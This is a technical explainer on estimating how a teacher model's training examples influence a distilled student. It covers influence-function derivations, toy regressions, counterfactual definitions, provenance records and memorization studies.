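# Tracing a distilled student's behavior back to its teacher's training data by chaining influence estimates

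## Distillation and influence functions

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. A developer collects the teacher's answers or probabilities on many inputs and trains the student on them. The student is usually smaller than the teacher and needs less compute to run. Its behavior depends directly on the teacher's outputs and indirectly on the teacher's own training data, which the student may never be trained on.

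Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate how a trained model would change if one of its training examples were given slightly more weight. Each estimate covers only one round of training, so tracing a student's behavior back to the teacher's training examples requires chaining two estimates, one for each model.

### The pipeline

The stages run in this order:

teacher data → teacher training → generation prompts → sampled outputs → filter → student training → observed behavior

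Each teacher example $z$ has a training loss $\ell(z)$, which is large when the model fits the example badly. Training lowers the average loss and determines the teacher's weights $\theta$. The teacher then answers each generation prompt $u$ with one or more synthetic examples $x$, which are outputs that the student may train on. A filter, meaning any rule for choosing the student's training set from these outputs, removes some of them. Training on the rest determines the student's weights $\phi$. Finally, the investigator chooses a target measurement $m$, a single number that describes the student behavior in question, such as the log-probability of a particular answer.

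Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, publicly ran most of this pipeline for models that reason at length before answering. They compared 27 sources of code questions, 21 of math and 14 of science, and kept the questions that a language model either rated as difficult or answered at length. The teacher, an open-weight model named QwQ-32B, gave 16 answers per question. The student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on 1.2 million of the resulting examples and reached 53% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. To test filters on the answers, they generated 63,200 answers and, for each filter, trained on 31,600 of the answers that passed. No filter clearly beat training on all the answers, so the final pipeline filters only the questions. The release does not include QwQ-32B's own training data, without which nobody can compute the teacher's half of the trace.

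### What a teacher can pass on

A language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary at each step. A developer with access to all of these probabilities can train the student to match them. Lambert and Luccioni (2026) did this in *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* with a 32-billion-parameter teacher from OLMo-2, a model family with open weights and an open training method. At each position, they stored the teacher's 100 highest logits, the raw scores used to compute the probabilities. The student's loss combined the usual penalty for giving the reference token low probability with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' distributions, which is zero only when the distributions match.

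In a separate pipeline Lambert and Luccioni passed on sampled text. They kept the original prompts, replaced the dataset's answers with answers from the teacher, and trained the student on these as if they were correct. The two methods are closer than they look. At a given position the KL divergence is an average over tokens $y$ drawn from the teacher:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[\log p_\theta(y) - \log p_\phi(y)\big]$$

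Replacing the average with one sampled token and dropping $\log p_\theta(y)$, which does not depend on the student's weights, leaves $-\log p_\phi(y)$, the ordinary loss for training on text. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) therefore treats fine-tuning on teacher text as distillation with sampled tokens.

The difference is large for tracing influence, though. When the student trains on the teacher's probabilities, a small change in the teacher's weights shifts those probabilities smoothly, and the student's loss shifts with them. When the student trains on sampled text, the same change leaves the existing text as it is and alters only the chance that the teacher would have produced it, so the calculation has to work with that chance. Developers often have to use sampled text, since many closed-model services do not expose logits, as *Inverse RL Helps Align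 AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) notes.

The teacher's weights can also be the student's starting point. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes a family of models pruned from a 24-billion-parameter parent, Mistral Small 3.1. The developers cut the parent to 14 billion parameters, then to 8 billion, then to 3 billion, and trained the model on the parent's logits after each cut. The teacher's training data can affect such a student through the inherited weights before the student trains on any teacher outputs. A student may also have several teachers. For instruction-following, the developers switched to the logits of a different model, Mistral Medium 3.

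### Influence in one training stage

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought influence functions into deep learning from robust statistics. Researchers now use them on language models to debug unwanted outputs, choose training data and find the examples behind a harmful behavior. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) provides an open-source library that supports all three uses. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) checked high-scoring examples against models retrained without the relevant data, and found that the examples were relevant on average but often lacked the exact property under study.

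Take a teacher with $N$ training examples and give one of them, $z$, a small extra weight $\epsilon$. The best weights are now a function of $\epsilon$:

$$\theta^\star(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(z_i, \theta) + \epsilon\, \ell(z, \theta)$$

At $\epsilon = 0$ this is the teacher as it stands. The influence of $z$ on the weights is the rate at which $\theta^\star$ moves as $\epsilon$ leaves zero. A smooth function is flat at its minimum, so the gradient of the whole expression (the vector of its first derivatives) is zero at $\theta^\star(\epsilon)$, whatever the value of $\epsilon$. Differentiating that condition with respect to $\epsilon$ gives $H_T \, d\theta^\star/d\epsilon + \nabla\ell(z) = 0$ at $\epsilon = 0$, and therefore

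$$\frac{d\theta^\star}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0} = -H_T^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(z, \theta^\star)$$

The gradient $\nabla\ell(z)$ points in the direction in which the loss on $z$ rises fastest. The minus sign reverses this direction, because giving an example more weight moves the model toward fitting that example better. If small changes to the model's parameters don't affect the loss on $z$, the gradient and the influence are both zero.

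$H_T$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the teacher's average training loss, which measures how sharply that loss curves in each direction. The inverse Hessian shrinks the step where the curvature is strong, because a small move there greatly raises the loss on the other examples, and allows large steps where the loss is nearly flat. Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as the "resistance" of the other training points. When they left it out for a simple classifier that separates handwritten 1s from 7s, every training image with the same label as the test image appeared to help, although many of them did harm.

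The derivation assumes that training reached a true minimum and that the Hessian $H_T$ is invertible. Large neural networks seldom meet either condition, so practitioners use an invertible approximation to $H_T$.

A shift in the weights is hard to interpret by itself, so the last step is to turn it into a shift in some measurement. By the chain rule, the rate at which $m$ changes with $\epsilon$ is the rate at which $m$ changes with the weights times the rate at which the weights change with $\epsilon$:

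$$I_m(z) = -\nabla_\theta m(\theta^\star)^\top H_T^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(z, \theta^\star)$$

Positive influence means the measurement rises when $z$ gets more weight. Grosse, Bae and colleagues explain in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) that adding another copy of $z$ corresponds to $\epsilon = +1/N$, and removing $z$ corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/N$, which cancels its term in the average. The estimated effect of removing $z$ is therefore $-1/N$ times its influence.

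Sign conventions vary between papers. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) computes the effect of taking weight away from $z$, and its formula has no minus sign. Sindlinger and colleagues use the same convention but measure the loss on a test sequence. Loss is the negative of log-probability, so the two sign reversals cancel. An example that makes the sequence more likely therefore scores positive in their formula, as it does in the formula above when $m$ is a log-probability.

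Koh and Liang compared the removal estimate with actual retraining. For a handwritten-digit classifier, they retrained the model without each of the 500 training images in turn that had the largest estimated influence on one test image. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. For a small neural network that had not fully converged, the correlation between them was 0.86 over the 100 most influential images. Both experiments involved a single training stage, with no student trained afterward.

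### A teacher with one weight

As a toy example, suppose the teacher is a line through the origin, $y = \theta x$, trained on the points (1,1), (2,2) and (1,3) with half the squared error as its loss. The best slope is $\theta = \sum xy / \sum x^2 = 8/6 \approx 1.333$.

We can now estimate the effect of removing (1,3). The line passes 1.667 below that point, so the gradient of the point's loss is −1.667. The Hessian is the average of $x^2$, which is 6/3 = 2. The point's influence on the slope is −(1/2)(−1.667) = 0.833, which is positive because giving the point more weight raises the slope. Multiplying by −1/3 gives an estimated change of −0.278. Refitting the line to the two remaining points gives a slope of exactly 1, a change of −0.333.

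The estimate falls short because it is linear in the weight on the removed point, while the exact slope is not. With extra weight $\epsilon$ on (1,3), the exact slope is $(8/3 + 3\epsilon)/(2 + \epsilon)$. The influence is the derivative of this expression at $\epsilon = 0$, but removing the point means setting $\epsilon = -1/3$. The estimate uses a Hessian that still includes the removed point. Removing it lowers the sum of squares from 6 to 5, so the slope moves 6/5 as far as the estimate predicts.

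Statisticians call a point's share of that resistance its leverage, which is 1/6 here. In least-squares regression, the exact change in the weights is the linear estimate divided by one minus the leverage. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives a theorem for computing every leave-one-out result from a single fit. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) also attributes the gap between the estimate and the exact change to this factor, which is missing when the Hessian is computed on the full data and appears when the Hessian leaves out the removed point.

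| Point removed | Leverage | Estimated change in slope | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 1/6 | +0.056 | +0.067 |
| (2,2) | 2/3 | +0.222 | +0.667 |
| (1,3) | 1/6 | −0.278 | −0.333 |

The error varies between points, and here it changes the ranking. The point (1,3) has the largest estimated influence, but removing (2,2) moves the slope twice as far, because (2,2) supplies two thirds of the resistance to changes in the slope. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) reports the same kind of reversal in a larger regression, where the point with the highest influence estimate was not the one whose removal changed the prediction most. With one weight and a million examples, the average leverage is one in a million, so the error is negligible for most points, though outliers can still have high leverage.

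### Where the student's own data run out

The same formula applies to the student, with $\phi$ for the weights, $H_S$ for the Hessian and the synthetic examples as training data. The student-side score, $\tau$, is the influence of one synthetic example $x$ on the target measurement. If the student trained only on the teacher's output, the scores cover only synthetic examples. No teacher example $z$ appears in the student's loss, so there is no weight on $z$ to vary. A high $\tau$ identifies a text that affected the student, but not why the teacher produced it.

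In *Distributional Statistics Restore Training Data Auditability in One-step Distilled Diffusion Models*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested existing detectors that look for signs that an image generator has memorized a particular image. The detectors beat chance on teacher models but were nearly random on students trained only on teacher outputs, across three image datasets and two distillation methods. As a set, however, the students' images were closer to the teacher's training images than to comparable images from outside the training set. This comparison spans both training stages, but it measures resemblance between whole sets of images rather than the effect of any single example in the teacher's training data.

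Reading the synthetic examples is not a reliable substitute for tracing influence. According to *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?* (2025), a student may pick up what the teacher memorized about mislabeled training images from synthetic images that look quite different from the originals.

*From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) studies models for tabular data that train on artificial tasks. It links a model's behavior first to influential tasks and then to the source that generated each task. The second step is easy in this setting because each task's source is on record. A teacher leaves no record of which examples led to an output, so the investigator has to estimate that link as well. The single-stage formula provides the estimate when $m$ is the teacher's log-probability of producing $x$ in answer to prompt $u$. The resulting teacher-side score, $s$, is positive when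 extra weight on $z$ would have made that output more likely.

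## What a chained estimate is meant to measure

Suppose an investigator asks how a student would behave if the teacher had never trained on example $z$. The answer depends on what the investigator assumes about the rest of the pipeline. Without $z$, the teacher would have slightly different weights and might write different text, which the student might then train on. A rerun can also either reuse the original random choices in training and sampling or make new ones.

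### Four ways to remove an example

Let $\xi$ stand for all the random choices in the pipeline: the initial weights and data order of both models, and the draws that pick each token of synthetic text. Let $m(D, \xi)$ be the target measurement after a run with teacher data $D$ and choices $\xi$. "Removing $z$" can then mean any of the following:

- Rerun everything with new random choices $\xi'$. The change is $m(D \setminus z, \xi') - m(D, \xi)$.
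- Retrain the teacher but keep the synthetic dataset frozen. The effect through that dataset is zero by construction.
- Rerun everything with the same random choices. The change is $m(D \setminus z, \xi) - m(D, \xi)$.
- Average over many random choices. The change is $\mathbb{E}_\xi[m(D \setminus z, \xi)] - \mathbb{E}_\xi[m(D, \xi)]$.

The one-weight teacher shows how much these can differ. Its slope was 1.333 with the point (1,3) and 1 without it. Suppose this teacher labels two new inputs, 1 and 2, and we add a random error with standard deviation 1 to each label to represent sampling. A student that fits a line through the origin to these labels gets the slope $\theta + (e_1 + 2e_2)/5$, where $\theta$ is the teacher's slope and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the errors.

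| Counterfactual | Change in the student's slope without (1,3) |
|---|---|
| One rerun with new errors | −0.333 on average, with standard deviation 0.632 |
| Frozen labels | 0 |
| Rerun with the same errors | −0.333 every time |
| Average over many errors | −0.333 |

A single rerun with new errors moves the slope in the wrong direction about 30% of the time. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 takes about 40 pairs of runs.

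A strict deletion request nevertheless requires a full rerun. One established method for verified deletion splits the training data among separate models, so that deleting an example means retraining only one of them. *Efficient Verified Machine Unlearning For Distillation* (2025) points out that in distillation, however, information about the teacher's data spreads throughout the student, so deleting an example from that data means retraining the student completely.

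Reusing the same errors is harder with text than in the toy example. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) does it with the Gumbel-max trick. At each position, the sampler adds an independent random number from the Gumbel distribution to every token's logit and picks the token with the highest total. Every token keeps its usual probability, but all the randomness comes from the added numbers, which an investigator can save and reuse with an altered model. If nobody saved them, the paper's algorithm draws values consistent with the text the model wrote. When Ravfogel and colleagues reused the noise with edited versions of GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8b, edits aimed at one concept, such as gender, also changed unrelated completions. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) reuses the noise after a change to the prompt, to produce versions of pupils' writing that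 aim at a different score. Both papers cover only the generation step, and neither removes training data or trains a student on the generated text.

The replayed text also depends on how the sampler turns random numbers into tokens. Suppose that removing $z$ changes the probabilities of tokens A, B and C from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. A simple sampler draws a number between 0 and 1 and gives each token a stretch of that range as long as its probability. If the stretches run in the order A, B, C, a third of the draws that used to give B now give C. If B comes first, every draw that gave B still does. The two samplers have identical output probabilities before and after the removal, so the average over draws is the same for both. No one can tell from the outputs alone which sampler the developer used, but a developer who kept the sampling code and the seed can check.

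### Effects as changes in a distribution

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) defines the effect of $z$ across possible training runs. Training on a dataset $D$ involves random choices, so it produces a distribution of possible models, and therefore a distribution $\mu_D$ of the target measurement. The effect of $z$ is $\Delta(\mu_D, \mu_{D \setminus z})$, where the investigator chooses how $\Delta$ compares the two distributions. A difference in means gives the familiar average effect. Alternatives include the change in variance and the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

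Which example counts as most influential can depend on whether influence is measured by the change in the average prediction or in its variance. In a small regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing one point shifted the average most, while removing another barely shifted it but made the predictions far more uncertain. They also found handwritten digits that mainly affected the variance, and confirmed this by retraining. Defining influence as a change in the distribution of trained models helps explain why influence estimates often correlate poorly with the results of removing a single example, since the change is too small to detect with a few retrained models. All of these experiments involve one training stage.

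Extending the definition to distillation, which their paper does not do, means letting $\xi$ cover the teacher's training, the sampling and the student's training together. The chained estimate then has a definite target:

$$I^{\text{chain}}_m(z) = \frac{d}{d\epsilon}\, \mathbb{E}_\xi\big[m(\phi(X_\epsilon))\big]\Big|_{\epsilon=0}$$

Here $X_\epsilon$ is the synthetic dataset generated by a teacher trained with extra weight $\epsilon$ on $z$, and nothing else about the student's training changes. In the toy example, the student's average slope equals the teacher's, so (1,3) has the same influence on both, 0.833.

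The average over draws is needed when the student trains on sampled text. A small enough change in the teacher's weights changes the probability of a text but not the text already drawn, so the derivative for any one set of draws is zero. Removing $z$ entirely might still change a token and everything after it.

### Debugging, auditing and compensation

An engineer debugging a student wants to know why this particular model gives a certain answer. A fresh run might produce a model without the fault, so the same-draw counterfactual fits best. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, call the one-stage version single-model attribution. They fix the initial weights and data order so that only changes in the data can change the output. When they dropped random 1% subsets of a Gemma-2B model's instruction data and retrained it, their predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual results.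 *MathaMAGICal* (2026) reports correlations of only 0.17 to 0.22 for a complete run of an 86-million-parameter model, but 0.86 to 0.99 over windows of 100 training steps in a larger model. For sampled text, an engineer can use chained estimates to find suspect training examples and then replay the pipeline without them.

An auditor usually judges a training process that will produce more models, so the chance outcome of a single run matters less than a teacher example's effect across runs. The average effect is a natural starting point, but the auditor needs the whole distribution because an average can hide rare harm. For example, if a teacher example makes the student reveal a password in one run out of fifty, the average barely changes.

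The average also suits compensation, because if two owners supply interchangeable documents, payment should not depend on which one the sampler happened to echo. But if the model that earned the money copied one owner's passage, that owner has a claim about what happened, which an average over models that nobody sold doesn't address. A claim of copying therefore calls for the same-draw counterfactual, even though the average suits a general license fee. Neither measure determines how to divide a payment among contributors, since the effects of removing each contributor's documents need not add up to the total effect.

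### Effects that bypass the synthetic data

An example from the teacher's training data can also influence the student directly. It may appear in the student's own pretraining data, or in the training data of a checkpoint that both models share, as when the student is pruned from the teacher.

Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, defines a direct effect by holding everything between cause and outcome constant. The frozen dataset does exactly this, so any change that remains came by a direct path. Pearl also explains that holding variables constant cannot isolate an indirect effect. The investigator has to combine two scenarios. A later paper, *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019), subtitled *An Information Theoretic Perspective*, restates Pearl's definitions as formulas, which can be adapted to distillation as follows. Let $M(a, b)$ be the average measurement, where $a$ is 1 if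 the student's own data and starting weights include the effect of $z$ and 0 if they don't, and $b$ does the same for the teacher that wrote the synthetic data. Then

$$\text{total} = M(1,1) - M(0,0), \qquad \text{direct} = M(1,0) - M(0,0), \qquad \text{indirect} = M(0,1) - M(0,0)$$

Suppose the student recites a phrase with probability 0 when neither path is open, 0.9 through its own data alone, 0.8 through the synthetic data alone, and 0.95 through both. The indirect effect is 0.8 for a student that never saw the phrase elsewhere. If the student did see it elsewhere, the synthetic data add only 0.05, which is $M(1,1) - M(1,0)$. A chained estimate computed on the actual student is the equivalent of this second difference for a small change in weight. Effects along separate paths add up when the changes in weight are very small, but may not when data are removed entirely. Where there are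 several direct paths, *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) describes path-specific effects, which could separate the pretraining path from the checkpoint path.

In published distillation experiments, a passage can often influence the student both directly and through the teacher. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter teacher on a million web passages, then trained a smaller student to match its probabilities on the same passages. The student memorized 706 of them. A baseline model of the student's size, trained without the teacher, had memorized 676 of those 706, so the direct path could have been enough. When they dropped the 706 passages from the student's training and kept the same teacher, the new student memorized only four passages. This doesn't separate the paths either,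 because dropping a passage also removes the teacher's probabilities for it.

### Influence, provenance and resemblance

A chained estimate is a form of contributive attribution, which finds the training data that influenced an output. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes this from corroborative attribution, which finds sources that support the output.

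A resemblance between a model's output and a training example can suggest where to look for influence. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) prompted OLMo 2 13B with only the opening of its chat format, collected a million outputs and matched each one to its nearest fine-tuning example. One generated math question differed from a training example mainly in its answer options. The pair scored 0.986 for similarity of meaning and 0.699 for similarity of characters. They conclude that distillation is partly indirect training on the teacher's original data. Their results are good evidence that this indirect path exists, but a close match doesn't measure influence, because the teacher might have written the same question without that example, after training on similar ones.

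Source identification means determining which model wrote a text. Armstrong (2026), in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, trained a classifier to identify which of seven language models wrote a financial-risk passage. It was right 98.7% of the time on the original passages, 53.1% after paraphrasing and 29.0% after rewriting in a different style. Guessing would be right about 14% of the time. A filter that rewrites text can therefore obscure which model wrote it.

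Armstrong then tested whether source information helps choose training data. In each of three rounds, a 3-billion-parameter model wrote 160 passages, a selection rule kept 80, and the model trained on those. One rule kept the passages that a source classifier found hardest to assign. Another kept those that a separate reference model found most predictable. Perplexity on human text, a measure of prediction error, rose by 7.37 points per round under the source rule, 7.54 under the predictability rule, and 7.39 under random selection. The experiment detected no benefit from source-based selection ($p = 0.746$), but this does not show that the rules are equivalent. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.794 to +1.267, and with five runs per rule, the difference had to be about 1.5 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The experiment compared ways of choosing synthetic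 examples and did not trace anything to a teacher's training data.

For reasoning distillation, *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) attributes each sentence of a student's answer to a model. The method runs the answer through the teacher, the student before distillation, and the distilled student, and computes each model's typical per-token probability for every sentence. If all three probabilities are roughly equal, the sentence is "shared". Otherwise, it is a "teacher" sentence if its probability is clearly higher under the teacher than under the original student, and a "student" sentence if it is clearly lower. If those two probabilities are roughly equal but the distilled student's differs, the sentence is "boosted".

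Teacher sentences appeared more often in correct answers than in wrong ones, especially early on. Training on the responses with the most teacher sentences also raised average benchmark scores by 1.7 to 2.5 points over choosing responses at random. The method estimates which model was more likely to write a sentence, but it does not identify the data that made that model likely to write it. If both models learned a sentence from the same document through a shared ancestor, the method would label the sentence shared or boosted without identifying the document.

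### What the records can establish

Provenance is the history of how a synthetic example was made, and an investigator can't always reconstruct it afterward. *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution* (Chang and Zhu, 2026) shows this with two histories. In one, source $z$ generates a training item $x$. In the other, a different source $z'$ generates the same item, and someone later labels it $z$. The stored item, dataset list, training run and behavior are identical in both. A trace to $z$ should include $x$ only if $z$ generated it, but any method that uses only these records must give the same answer in both cases.

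Their sources are specifications given to a generator, but the argument extends to teacher data. Two teachers, only one of which trained on $z$, can write the same sentence. Chang and Zhu recommend that a pipeline keep:

- a hash (a digital fingerprint) of each item and its content
- the source specification and the rule for selecting it
- the versions of the generator, prompt and code, and the sampling temperature
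- the item's status before and after filtering
- the exact version of the dataset that included the item
- the identity of the training run and of the output under study

They also want each link to have a type, such as "generated-from" or "trained-on". A chained estimate also requires the teacher's training data and checkpoint, and the student's starting checkpoint and other training data, to check for direct paths. A same-draw rerun also requires the random seeds. In their audit of 113 synthetic Japanese speech recordings, every recording had a linked transcript and notes, but undated model names and an unversioned checking prompt prevented exact tracing to the source.

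Knowing how each training example was generated doesn't show which examples influenced a model's behavior. *From Behavior to Provenance* tested this with 5,000 synthetic tasks whose generating mechanisms were all recorded. Removing the 5% of tasks with the highest influence scores and retraining lowered the model's mean ROC-AUC on real datasets by 0.013. (ROC-AUC measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) Removing random tasks lowered it by 0.002, with a standard deviation of 0.004 across four runs. Yet when the same scores were used to identify tasks whose mechanism matched the behavior, the ROC-AUC was only 0.55 to 0.62. Another estimator, TracIn, was better at ranking tasks with a matching mechanism at the top, but removing its top tasks had less effect. Choosing tasks by resemblance did worse than choosing at random. The generator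 in this study was a program rather than a trained model, so the removal test covers only the student's side of the chain.

### Two test cases

Suppose a fact appears in a thousand of the teacher's training documents, and the teacher states it with probability $n/(n+10)$ after training on $n$ of them. Removing one document lowers the probability by about 0.00001, and removing all thousand lowers it from 0.99 to 0. The thousand separate effects add up to about 0.01, or 1% of the joint effect. These are exact removal effects, so the gap would remain even without the numerical errors that redundancy also causes. It therefore makes more sense to measure the effect of removing the whole group. Even if the whole group is removed, the student may keep the fact, because something so widely repeated is probably in its own pretraining data too.

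Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, measured a similar effect in a single training stage. They trained 1,000 copies of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on random halves of 1,500 question-and-answer records, some with near-duplicates that differed by one token. Their measure, from *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021), compares average performance on an example between models that trained on it and models that didn't, averaging over the rest of the data as well as over random draws. A record's effect on the model's loss for that same record was 1.41 for unique records and 0.50 for those with near-duplicates. Yet the model's answers overlapped with the original text about five times as much for records with near-duplicates. A record can therefore have a low individual score and a high risk of being copied.

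Suppose a passage appears in one teacher document, and the teacher repeats it once in a million outputs. A developer who generates 10,000 outputs has about a 1% chance of including it. Suppose the passage did get in and raised the student's chance of reciting it by 0.5. Removing the document while keeping the same random draws lowers that chance by the full 0.5. Averaged over draws, the document's effect is about 0.005. If the synthetic dataset is held fixed, the effect is zero. The 0.5 figure is suitable for an engineer or an owner alleging copying, and the average is suitable for setting a license fee in advance.

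Borkar and colleagues offer some evidence on how often a student memorizes passages that its teacher memorized. Their teacher memorized 1,955 passages that the baseline did not. The student trained on the teacher's probabilities memorized 18 of these, and a student trained on the teacher's text memorized 50. The comparison covers both stages, but the researchers never retrained the teacher without the passages. The text-trained student also saw the first 50 tokens of each original passage, so part of each passage reached it directly. A cleaner test would retrain the teacher without a passage, generate new text from the same prompts, and train a student on that text and other data that exclude the passage entirely.

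## The chain when the teacher passes on probabilities or weights

A student is easiest to trace when it trains on the teacher's probabilities. Unlike sampled text, those probabilities change smoothly with the teacher's weights, so calculus can link the teacher's training to the student's. *Multi-Stage Influence Function* (Chen, Si and colleagues, 2020) derives a formula for influence across both stages of training when a model is pretrained on one task and then fine-tuned on another. The paper does not apply its approach to a teacher and a student, but doing so would require changing only what passes from the first stage to the second.

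### Joining the two stages

The teacher's stage is the single-stage result from before. Extra weight $\epsilon$ on $z$ moves the teacher's weights at the rate

$$\frac{d\theta^\star}{d\epsilon} = -H_T^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \ell(z)$$

Let $L_S(\phi, \theta)$ be the student's average training loss over the generation prompts. It depends on the student's weights $\phi$ and also on the teacher's weights $\theta$, because $\theta$ determines the probabilities the student has to match. Training adjusts $\phi$ while $\theta$ stays fixed, and ends at some $\phi^\star(\theta)$ where the gradient of $L_S$ with respect to $\phi$ is zero.

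If the teacher's weights move slightly, the student's best weights move too, and the gradient at the new optimum is again zero. The total derivative of that gradient with respect to $\theta$ must therefore be zero:

$$H_S\,\frac{d\phi^\star}{d\theta} + C = 0, \qquad C = \frac{\partial^2 L_S}{\partial\phi\,\partial\theta}$$

$C$ is the cross-derivative, the matrix that gives the change in the student's loss gradient when the teacher's weights change. It has one row for each student weight and one column for each teacher weight. Solving for the student's shift gives

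$$\frac{d\phi^\star}{d\theta} = -H_S^{-1}\,C$$

This step applies the implicit function theorem. *Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (Lorraine, Vicol and Duvenaud, 2019) uses the theorem to tune hyperparameters, which are settings that shape the training loss but stay fixed during training. The teacher's weights play the same role in the student's training. The paper calls a problem "pure-response" when the hyperparameters affect the final measurement only by changing the trained weights. A student that shares no weights with its teacher fits this description, since $m$ depends on $\phi$ alone.

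By the chain rule, the influence of $z$ on the student's behavior is the product of three rates: how $m$ changes with the student's weights, how those change with the teacher's weights, and how the teacher's weights change with $\epsilon$. The two minus signs cancel:

$$I^{\text{chain}}_m(z) = \nabla_\phi m^\top\, H_S^{-1}\, C\, H_T^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(z)$$

The vector $-C^\top H_S^{-1}\nabla_\phi m$ is the gradient of the student's behavior with respect to the teacher's weights. The chained estimate is therefore Koh and Liang's single-stage formula applied to the teacher, with the student's behavior as the measurement. An investigator can compute the gradient once per behavior and reuse it for every example in the teacher's training data.

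The derivation requires the following:

- Both models finished training at a minimum, and both losses are smooth nearby.
- Both Hessians are invertible. If $H_S$ is not, many sets of student weights may fit the teacher equally well, and the formula cannot determine which of them training would reach.
- The change in weight on $z$ is small enough for a linear approximation to hold in both stages.
- The prompts and the rest of the student's training stay the same, and $z$ has no other path to the student.

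Statisticians face a similar problem when one estimate feeds into another. *Two-Stage Estimation of Population Abundance with Robust Inference under Interacting Survey Protocols* (2026) uses a first-order expansion to carry the error of a first estimate into the equation for a second. It builds on work by Murphy and Topel, who showed that ignoring the first stage's uncertainty makes the final standard errors too small. These methods account for the combined error from all the first-stage data, whereas a chained estimate isolates one example's contribution.

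### The cross-derivative for teacher probabilities

The usual loss for matching probabilities is cross-entropy. For a given prompt, let $p$ be the teacher's probabilities and $q$ the student's, with one entry per token. The loss is $-\sum_k p_k \log q_k$. Both models turn logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials.

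Two standard facts about softmax give the result. The derivative of the loss with respect to the student's logits is $q - p$, so the student's gradient at this prompt is $J_S^\top (q - p)$, where $J_S$ is the Jacobian of the student's logits with respect to its weights. Only $p$ depends on the teacher. The derivative of $p$ with respect to the teacher's logits is $\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$, where $\mathrm{diag}(p)$ is the matrix with $p$ along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying by the teacher's own Jacobian $J_T$ and averaging over the $n$ prompts gives

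$$C = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_u J_S(u)^\top \big[\mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top\big]\, J_T(u)$$

Minimizing the KL divergence gives the same $C$, because the two losses differ only by a term that doesn't depend on the student. For a language model, every token position counts as a separate prompt, with the preceding text held fixed.

A prompt can transmit influence only if changing each model's weights can change its output on that prompt. Otherwise $J_T$ (for the teacher) or $J_S$ (for the student) is zero there, and the prompt contributes nothing. For a training example $z$ to have influence through that prompt, it must also change the teacher's probabilities there. Suppose $z$ is a chemistry text that changes only the teacher's answers to chemistry questions. If the developer distills only on poetry prompts, the chained influence of $z$ is zero, even if $z$ strongly affects the teacher's chemistry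 answers.

The middle matrix gives more weight to prompts where the teacher is uncertain. With two possible tokens, its diagonal entries are $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when the teacher gives each token probability 0.5 and about 0.01 when it gives one of them 0.99. The same small change in the teacher's logits therefore changes the student's targets about 25 times as much in the first case. This may make a passage that the teacher has memorized almost perfectly look unimportant, even though removing the only document that contains it could change the probabilities a great deal. The formula does not capture this effect because it covers only small changes.

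When the student matches the teacher's probabilities exactly, $H_S$ has the same form as $-C$, with $J_S$ in place of $J_T$, and $-H_S^{-1}C$ solves a weighted least-squares problem. The student's parameters change so that its logits follow the change in the teacher's logits as closely as its architecture allows. If the student is an exact copy of the teacher, $-H_S^{-1}C$ is the identity matrix, so the student's parameters change by the same amount as the teacher's.

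### How the student's loss changes the link

Some developers use other losses. *Knowledge Distillation as Semiparametric Inference* (Dao, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) analyzes two common ones: cross-entropy with a temperature that flattens or sharpens both models' probabilities, and the squared difference between the student's logits and the teacher's log-probabilities. For the squared loss, the same derivation gives $I - \mathbf{1}p^\top$ as the middle matrix, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. A change in the log-probability of a rare token then counts as much as the same change for a common one. Two students trained on identical probabilities with different losses can therefore depend on different parts of the teacher's data.

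Developers also often mix the distillation loss with an ordinary loss on correct labels. The labels do not depend on the teacher, so if their loss has weight $\alpha$ and the distillation loss has weight $1-\alpha$, $C$ is multiplied by $1-\alpha$. The labels still affect $H_S$, because their loss contributes to the curvature at the student's trained weights.

Dao and colleagues go further and use the labels to counteract the teacher's mistakes. They treat the teacher's probabilities as a stand-in for the true ones. Their bound on the student's error includes the teacher's error multiplied by a cross-derivative of the loss. To remove this first-order dependence on the teacher's error, they add a correction to the loss based on the difference between the labels and the teacher's probabilities.

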